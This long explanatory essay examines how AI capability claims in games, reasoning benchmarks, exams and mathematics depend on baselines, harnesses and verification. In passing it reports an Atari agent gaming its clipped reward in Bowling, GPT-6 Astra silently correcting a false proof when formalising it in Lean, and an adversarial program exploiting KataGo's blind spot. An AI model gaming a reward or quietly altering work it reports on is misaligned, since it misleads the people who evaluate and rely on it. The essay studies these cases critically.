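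Later writers did not always distinguish between the two versions. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper about a different game, lists "AlphaStar Final" with 10 wins and 1 loss against professionals. That matches the combined record of the early matches and the camera version's defeat, so the paper appears to have credited the restricted program with its less restricted predecessors' record.

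### OpenAI Five and the missing heroes

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one "hero" from a list of more than a hundred. The heroes have different powers, and much of the skill lies in choosing a combination that works against the other team's. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, could not play most of the heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's own paper, calls this one of the program's main limitations and gives 17 as the number of heroes in its standard pool.

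OpenAI Five's matches had more restrictions at first. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between people and machines, recounts complaints about these restrictions. Each player had a private, invulnerable courier to deliver items, while in the normal game each team shared one courier that opponents could kill. The program also could not fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often risk a battle over. A Motherboard article compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy", and tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions, though not the limit on heroes, before the program played professionals at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018. It lost there, but in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0.

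OpenAI tested how a larger hero pool affected training and found that using 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. This suggests that the extra training required, rather than some basic obstacle, kept the pool small. But the researchers measured progress in games that used just five heroes. The experiment therefore shows that learning 80 heroes did not much delay learning those five, but not how well the program would have played the other 75. Beating the world champions at Dota 2 was impressive, but reports of the win needed to include the 17-hero limit.

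OpenAI Five also played few professional matches. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games* reports eight, all wins, and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the program's true win rate. The lower bound is 63% because a team with that win rate would win eight games in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025). The eight wins are therefore good evidence that the program was better than its opponents, but weak evidence that it was unbeatable.

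OpenAI made up for the small number of professional matches by letting the public play its program. Over a few days in April 2019 the program played 7,257 games and won more than 99% of them. That many games removes most of the statistical doubt, but it changes the human baseline from strong professionals to players of mixed strength, because anyone could enter. This comparison of professional and public games comes from a paper by Tencent's researchers, who reported both kinds of test for their own program, which plays the similar game Honor of Kings with 40 heroes. It won 40 of 42 matches against top players and 97.7% of about 642,000 public games.

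### A tester's score and a world record

Old Atari video games have no opponent to beat, so researchers compare scores. In 2015 DeepMind published a paper in Nature entitled "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning". Its program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, with the same design and settings for every game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary of the work, gave the formula that became standard:

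normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play counts as 0% and the human baseline, a professional games tester, as 100%. The paper's threshold for "human-level" was 75%, which DQN exceeded in more than half of the games. A reader of the title would probably expect a score of 100%, and in a larger share of the games.

An agent's normalised score can depend heavily on which human it is compared with. Suppose that in an invented game, random play earns 100 points and the human tester earns 1,100. An agent then needs 850 points for a normalised score of 75%. An agent with 2,100 points has a normalised score of (2,100 − 100) / (1,100 − 100), or 200%, and looks twice as good as a person. If the tester's score is replaced with a world record of 101,100, the same agent's normalised score is 2,000 / 101,000, or about 2%.

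In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found world records for 58 games and scored them with the usual formula, which compares play with that of a human tester. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's level, while the median for Rainbow, a much improved successor to DQN, was about 200%. The researchers then built a stronger version, Rainbow-IQN, and measured it against the records instead of the tester. Its median was 3.1%, and it beat the record in 4 of the 58 games. One of their charts labels the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, so papers have described the same person's play as both professional and beginner.

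Toromanoff and colleagues also found that the rules of the test held the agents back. Most researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes, while people had set their records over several hours. Without the limit, Rainbow-IQN beat four records instead of one. Its training was another handicap, because the software counted every reward as at most one point, while the researchers reported the game's actual score. In Bowling, the agent did well by the training measure by avoiding strikes and knocking the pins down a few at a time.

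World records are a harsh baseline, however, because a record is the best game anyone has registered, whereas the agent's figure was an average over 100 games. A skilled player's average would also fall well short of the record. Beating the tester's score does not show that an agent is "superhuman", and an agent can be "human-level" without matching the record, so anyone making either claim needs to state which baseline they used.

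In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline in all 57 Atari games in the usual set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that such agents were far from superhuman, because people still held most of the records and learned faster. On this view, a superhuman agent has to surpass people in both final score and speed of learning. Agents do learn more slowly than people. Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play per game. But learning quickly and playing well are separate abilities, and an agent that needs 39 days of practice can still play better than anyone.

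### Beating a Go program that plays better than you

By the 2020s, Go programs were much stronger than any professional under ordinary conditions, and KataGo was among the strongest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing good Go. In the best-known attack, it let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late.

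The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided and win consistently. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024, members of the same group tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

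"Superhuman" can describe a program's average play or its worst case. KataGo is superhuman on average, because it nearly always beats people who are trying to play good Go. It failed the worst-case standard, which requires that no person be able to beat it reliably, whatever they try. Headlines saying that humans had retaken Go were an overclaim, because the attack exploits a blind spot in the program and does not make anyone a stronger player against other people. Calling the attack a mere trick would be an underclaim, since the wins count under the rules of Go.

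Human champions have blind spots too, but after falling into a trap they watch for it in later games, which a fixed program can't do. IBM adjusted Deep Blue overnight, giving it some of a person's ability to learn from defeat, and DeepMind kept supplying new agents, so MaNa had no fixed opponent to learn about. Kasparov's terms for a third match, published games and no adjustments, would have been much closer to a worst-case test. In games, people usually want to know a system's average strength. The worst case matters more when somebody has a motive to make the system fail, and an unbeaten record against opponents who never looked for a weakness is poor evidence of how it would do then.

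### Who finished Pokémon?

All these programs were trained specifically for their games. Since 2025, developers have also had general-purpose language models play Pokémon Red and Blue, role-playing games from the 1990s that children routinely finish. The player explores a world, collects eight badges, and enters a "Hall of Fame" after winning the last battles. Entering the Hall of Fame is an unusually clear criterion for completion, but it is difficult to say what completed the game.

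A language model cannot press buttons by itself, so each one that played Pokémon relied on a harness, software that connects it to the game, and the harnesses differed. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red. In May Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, using an independent developer's harness that turned the game's map into text and let the model call on helper agents for hard puzzles. The developer warned against treating the run as a benchmark or comparing it directly with Claude's, because the two models had different tools and information. In August OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red with another harness. These runs show that Gemini and GPT-5 each completed a game with help from software, but not which of the three models was the best player. Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 are similarly hard to compare across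 harnesses.

*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article from September, reports a developer's claim that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in less than a week. The headline contrasts this with chatbots that had stalled for months. But Jev only had to pick from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5, which is a language model, coached it through the dead ends. The win depended on the list and Claude as well as Jev, so it is weak evidence that Jev succeeded where language models fail.

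The developer could run two easy tests to separate Jev's contribution from that of the list and the coach. One would run Jev again without the coaching, and the other would keep the coaching but replace Jev with a program that picks from the list at random. If the random program reached the Hall of Fame in about the same time, most of the skill would be in the list and the coach.

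## What does a top score on a reasoning test show?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, and reported that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the test, had run Astra with two different harnesses, and the model scored 99.9% with one and 62.7% with the other. Nobody disputes the scores, but people disagree about which one measures reasoning. Two earlier disputes, over a mathematics contest in 2025 and a law exam in 2023, were mainly about who marked the answers and which people the model was compared with.

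### The games and the scoring

The foundation described the test's design, a set of 135 games, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help. Astra's headline scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish but does show to companies' models during testing.

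Finishing a game is not enough for full marks. The foundation counts every action that affects the game, but not the thinking between actions, and scores each completed level by this formula:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The software stops a model at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. A model can earn limited extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its total cannot exceed 100%.

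Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people need, or by getting stuck early in most games, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

### What "human" means in ARC-AGI-3

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions and one attempt per game, and they earned a fee of at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so anyone who failed the level doesn't affect the baseline.

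When the test launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the median player's performance on 14 April. The foundation had found that one lucky run could set the standard for everyone. It put the combined effect of the switch and a smaller change at about half a percentage point, far too little to explain Astra's result.

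The foundation also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

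The figures "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" measure different things. The first is the percentage of games that somebody solved, while the second is an efficiency score. A model that scores near 100% has therefore done much better than the average person in the study. An online critic who writes as momom2 called the contrast between the figures "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. That is too harsh, because the foundation published its rules and much of its data.

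### Two harnesses, two scores

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why Sol had done so badly on the test and blamed the foundation's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model produces before it answers. Sol still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

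OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it used one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

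The foundation ran both versions for Astra and published the results side by side in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, including the two that OpenAI had recommended. The "reasoning effort" setting in the table controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

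| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. This does not fit well with OpenAI's explanation for Sol, since a model that does no private reasoning should have none to preserve. Perhaps most of the gain came from a better record of the game, or perhaps "none" does not switch reasoning off completely. Testing the adapter's memory features one at a time would help to find out.

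The small differences between scores in the table mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. The 99.9% score is the best of six single runs, all above 96%. Chance may also partly explain why Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The same policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

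### Which score is fairer?

One reason to use the standard harness is that if each company supplied its own memory system, the scores would be as hard to compare as the Pokémon runs. The foundation also wants to avoid crediting a model for human engineering, and it has good evidence that this can happen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built for the test. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others.

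Unlike the Duke harness, OpenAI's settings are general features that any paying developer can use, and neither contains advice about puzzle games. The standard harness also puts the model at an odd disadvantage, because the human players, unlike the model, could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning.

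The standard harness isn't quite neutral either. It favours models that write useful notes to themselves, which is a real skill but not the only way to remember. Later models' scores vary greatly with the harness. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports standard scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to late November, gives them 97.72%, 100% and 97.46%. The OpenAI and Google figures match the adapter scores that Faisal gives, and Anthropic's is probably an adapter score too. Anthropic is 10.9 points ahead of OpenAI on the standard harness but 2.28 points behind it in the ARC Prize table.

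The test is nearly saturated when models use adapters, but scores under the standard harness still separate the leading models. That is a practical reason to keep reporting both results, as the foundation has decided to do.

### How much of the gain came from Astra?

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and explains in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings. The two scores come from different harnesses, and some press reports repeated the comparison without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares both models on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

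TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol used retained reasoning and compaction in July and still scored only 38.3% on the public games. These may differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones (the foundation's documents disagree about which set is harder), but that is unlikely to account for a gap of some 60 points. Astra did far better than Sol with either kind of harness. The harness raised both models' scores, but only Astra with the harness reached 99.9%.

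ARC Prize's analysis of individual levels supports this. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they eventually won, and it acknowledged that Astra did not need more. It called the result a major milestone.

It also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had made clear at the test's launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Its reasons concern construct validity. The games are small, follow fixed rules, and have definite goals that a player can reach within minutes. Learning such games quickly is a real ability, and before 2026 few people would have predicted that a language model would soon do it more efficiently than most humans. But success in them is weak evidence about work where the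 goal is vague or the rules change, as is common outside games.

### Numbers that changed after the launch

Like the ARC score, other figures in the launch post depended on choices about the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's rate of hallucination, or false statements, on OpenAI's internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a later version of the post, Fable 5.1 was back at 87.8% and Sol at 5.5%.

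OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, so they were not all in OpenAI's own favour. But a difference of nearly ten points is larger than the variation OpenAI described. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the model's technical documentation did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be 11 answers on a 500-item test, which might be partly luck, but 220 answers on a 10,000-item test, which luck would be unlikely to explain.

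The ARC figure changed too. According to Forlini, OpenAI sent reporters a draft before the launch that gave the score as 98.6%. That matches the foundation's adapter run at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI therefore probably replaced one real result with a slightly better one, as its stated policy of reporting the highest score at any effort level allows. The change is tiny, but reporting the best of several runs will make any model look slightly better than it usually is.

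### Two gold medals in mathematics

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which is scored by software, a mathematical proof needs a judge. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students, sets six problems over two days and awards up to 7 points for each written solution. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had solved every problem except the sixth, for 35 points out of 42. That was the minimum for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 students won, five of them with perfect scores.

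OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its model's proofs independently and agree on the scores. DeepMind instead submitted its proofs to the IMO's own coordinators, who marked them by the criteria they used for students. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on the contest, argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which are not public, because one lost point would have lowered the result from gold to silver.

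Luong's point about the margin was right, and a company that picks its own judges invites suspicion. But the guidelines matter most for partial solutions, and OpenAI was claiming five complete ones. It also published the proofs, and readers who went through them online generally accepted the mathematics. They remarked mainly on the style, which was clipped and repetitive, like working notes. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, described DeepMind's proofs as clear and mostly easy to follow. The IMO gives no points for style, so this difference did not affect OpenAI's claim.

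Much of the public argument was about when the companies announced their results. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and DeepMind followed on 21 July. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to hold back until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Other people, citing contacts at the event, said the organisers had asked for a week's delay after the ceremony. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that OpenAI had not been part of any official arrangement, that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

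These accounts may all be true, if the organisers made one request to the companies working with them and a simpler one to OpenAI. OpenAI may have been rude to the students, but that has no bearing on whether its proofs were correct. The date matters to validity only because OpenAI announced a medal-level score before anyone outside its chosen panel could check it.

Dolinar said the IMO could not verify how either company's system had worked, how much computing power it had used or whether people had helped. The coordinators could confirm that DeepMind's proofs were correct, but not that the system had produced them under contest conditions. Both companies said their systems had kept to the students' time limits. DeepMind also disclosed that it had given its system a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general tips on IMO questions. The mathematician Terence Tao warned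 at the time that changes in format, such as letting a team submit only its best attempt, could turn a student who would miss bronze into a gold medallist. He said comparisons between AI systems and contestants therefore needed rules fixed in advance.

Experiments on a publicly available model soon supported Tao's point. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2025 questions and awarded its answers about 13 points, well short of bronze. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model repeatedly check and repair its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems. In their first version, they suggested a general method for two of the problems, which helped the model, and they judged the proofs themselves. Even so, the gap between the two results is a reason to ask anyone who claims a top score how many attempts the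 system made and who chose among them.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known earlier exam claim was about law. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and placed that score at about the 90th percentile. People often shortened the claim to "GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers".

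In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that GPT-4's percentile seemed to be based on results from February sittings of the bar exam in Illinois. Most American law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, so the February group includes many people who have already failed once, and its scores are lower. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score but compared it with a different group of test takers.

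| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th percentile | Not given in OpenAI's claim |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The right percentile to use depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a sensible baseline for a claim about law graduates, although Martínez had to make statistical assumptions to estimate that row. The last row is the relevant one for a claim about lawyers, because it excludes people who failed the exam. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 was average overall and poor at essays.

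Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice half of the exam, but found that the people who marked its essays had compared them with sample answers instead of following the official guidelines. The essay percentiles in every row of the table are therefore doubtful. Saying that GPT-4 failed would still understate its result, since 298 was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam.

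Later models have made the original dispute less important. In 2025, University of Maryland law professors gave OpenAI's o3 grades from B to A+ on eight of their final exams. This was a better test than GPT-4's in one respect, because the people who set the exams also graded the answers. By September 2026, OpenAI no longer listed a bar exam score among Astra's results. On legal work, the launch post quoted an executive at Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, who said that Astra approached the work "the way a discerning lawyer does". A customer's praise may be more useful to a law firm than an exam percentile, but it is much harder to check.

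Outsiders could correct some of these claims more easily than others. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile without access to the model, using better data about the people who sat the exam. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can mark the Olympiad proofs again, because the companies published them. Test conditions are harder to check afterwards. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun its experimental Olympiad model, and repeating Astra's best run would require access to the ARC Prize Foundation's private games and cost nearly $19,000.

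## When has AI solved an open problem in mathematics?

Olympiad markers know that every problem has a solution, but an open problem may have none. A claim to have solved one also raises questions that a contest does not: whether the proof is correct, whether the statement it proves matches the problem people had in mind, whether anyone has proved it before, whether the answer matters, and who deserves the credit. A claim can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In October 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a claim about ten solutions that were not new.

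### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind a large collection of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and labels each one open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a paper solving the problem.

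The website listed the problems as open because one person had not come across the papers that solved them, and Weil took the listing to mean that nobody had solved them. The papers' publication dates would have exposed the mistake. The Decoder reported that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can describe either a literature search or a new proof. Weil overclaimed by writing "previously unsolved", which rules out a literature search. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and the original post disappeared.

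GPT-5's search was useful because it found papers that Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed. He said its ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration. Anyone who concluded that GPT-5 had done nothing for mathematics understated its contribution.

### Erdős problems that AI did solve

AI systems soon began to solve problems on Bloom's list themselves. In late November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and this proof passed the check. But Erdős and three colleagues had published a harder version of the problem in 1996, and that version remained open.

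In January 2026, GPT-5.2 found an argument for Erdős problem 728, about factorials, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The original wording was loose enough to allow trivial answers, so people first had to work out what Erdős meant. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, and nobody found an earlier solution, although similar methods existed.

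Later that month GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281, and Tao reviewed the written argument. A commenter on Bloom's site then noticed that the same result followed from combining two much older theorems. The proof was correct and the argument was new, but the result could easily have been derived decades earlier.

The most important of these results came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This time outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof before OpenAI announced it, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it.

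### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The main one is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, which varies with place and time. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The right side contains its three causes: friction within the fluid, which depends on the viscosity *ν*; differences in the pressure *p*; and any outside force *f*, such as gravity. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

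Engineers use these equations every day, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down. In a "blow-up", a fluid starts out moving smoothly, but within a finite time its speed somewhere in the fluid grows beyond any limit. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing a real fluid.

A blow-up does not need infinite energy. Suppose a swirl shrinks to a tenth of its size in every direction while its speed grows tenfold. Its volume falls to a thousandth, so its energy, which is proportional to its volume times its speed squared, falls to 100/1,000, or a tenth. If the swirl keeps doing this, and each stage takes a hundredth as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, and the speed becomes infinite while the energy shrinks. The hard part is showing that a fluid obeying the equations can behave like this,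 since viscosity tends to smooth out such motion.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2000), the institute's official description of the problem, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Option | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
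|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to smooth motion for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth, fading far away and over time | Some start and some force lead to breakdown |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Smooth, fading over time | The same |

Fefferman wrote that the four options were meant to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. Options A and C could both be true, because fluids left alone might never break down even if a suitable force could make one do so. Two people could therefore have met the success criterion with results that sound contradictory.

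### What OpenAI proved

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of options C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. The vortex shrinks and speeds up until the speed at its centre becomes infinite, while the energy stays finite.

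Anyone can write down a motion that gets infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which Fefferman does not allow. The hard part of OpenAI's proof is constructing a motion whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

OpenAI found the proof with an internal model more capable than the GPT-6 Astra that customers could use. It gave some groups of agents options A and B and others options C and D, then passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". GPT-6 Astra spent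 another 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version of the proof.

### What the computer checked

To write a formal proof, someone must first translate the theorem and every term in it into a formal statement in Lean's language. Lean then checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier steps. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. For a long proof that no human has yet worked through, Lean's acceptance is much stronger evidence than a quick reading by experts.

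Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Problem 124 shows how a correct proof can answer an easier question than the interesting one. Option C has a similar subtlety. It requires that no smooth solution with finite energy exists for all time, so a solver who finds one solution that blows up must also rule out a second that starts the same way and stays smooth. A formal proof still makes it easier to decide whether OpenAI proved option C, because a mathematician can compare the final theorem and its definitions with Fefferman's text without following all 166 pages of the manuscript.

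Lean also does not check the written proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed that the original proof was sound.

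Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point the manuscript bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. This probably does not affect the main theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the manuscript is wrong, but they argue that human readers still need to check its individual steps.

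They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That rules out a perfect translator for all of mathematics, but people can still compare one theorem with one page of Fefferman's statement.

In September, Lei and Ren (2026) published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, a more readable account of the manuscript's vortex construction. They called OpenAI's result a major advance and claimed no original mathematics of their own. A second part, on how to cancel the remaining errors, followed in November.

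Understanding can lag much further behind a formal proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) described efforts to extract its strategy, which he expected to take some time. A formal proof can therefore establish that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why, but it does not show whether the result is new, whether it matters or who deserves the credit.

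### Did OpenAI solve the right problem?

OpenAI met the published criterion. Even Luis Silvestre, a University of Chicago mathematician who thinks a different question was more important, said that "the Clay problem is settled" (Howlett, 2026, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). The criterion was 26 years old, so nobody could accuse OpenAI of choosing it to suit the result. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years studying blow-ups with forces, defended the use of a force by saying that every known fluid is under some kind of outside force.

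Most specialists, however, wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without an applied force. When a force is applied, a critic can always suspect that its design, rather than the equations, caused the blow-up. This is why Howlett called option C a loophole.

Nine days after the announcement, the mathematicians Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) made this objection precise in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. They proved that OpenAI's construction cannot work without its force. Their argument depends on the difference between smooth and "analytic" functions. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine its values everywhere, so an analytic force that is zero throughout one region must be zero everywhere. A smooth force can act inside one region and be exactly zero outside it, as OpenAI's does.

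The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the force is analytic. By a known theorem, the fluid's velocity is then analytic too, at every moment before the supposed blow-up.
2. In OpenAI's construction, the core of the vortex is perfectly symmetric around its axis. If an analytic flow is symmetric in one small region, it must be symmetric everywhere.
3. A flow with that symmetry, whose speeds grow no faster than those in OpenAI's construction, does not blow up at that point.

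A force of zero is analytic, so removing the force removes the blow-up. Uniform gravity is constant and therefore also analytic, so it could not produce this blow-up either. That weakens Córdoba's defence, at least for this construction, because gravity is the most familiar outside force.

Some reporting has overstated the theorem's scope. The theorem covers OpenAI's construction and any other with the same symmetric core and pattern of growth, but a different construction might still work without a force. Howlett also described the force as "very contrived" and unlike anything in the real world. Constantin and colleagues excluded analytic forces, a mathematical category, and did not study which forces occur in nature.

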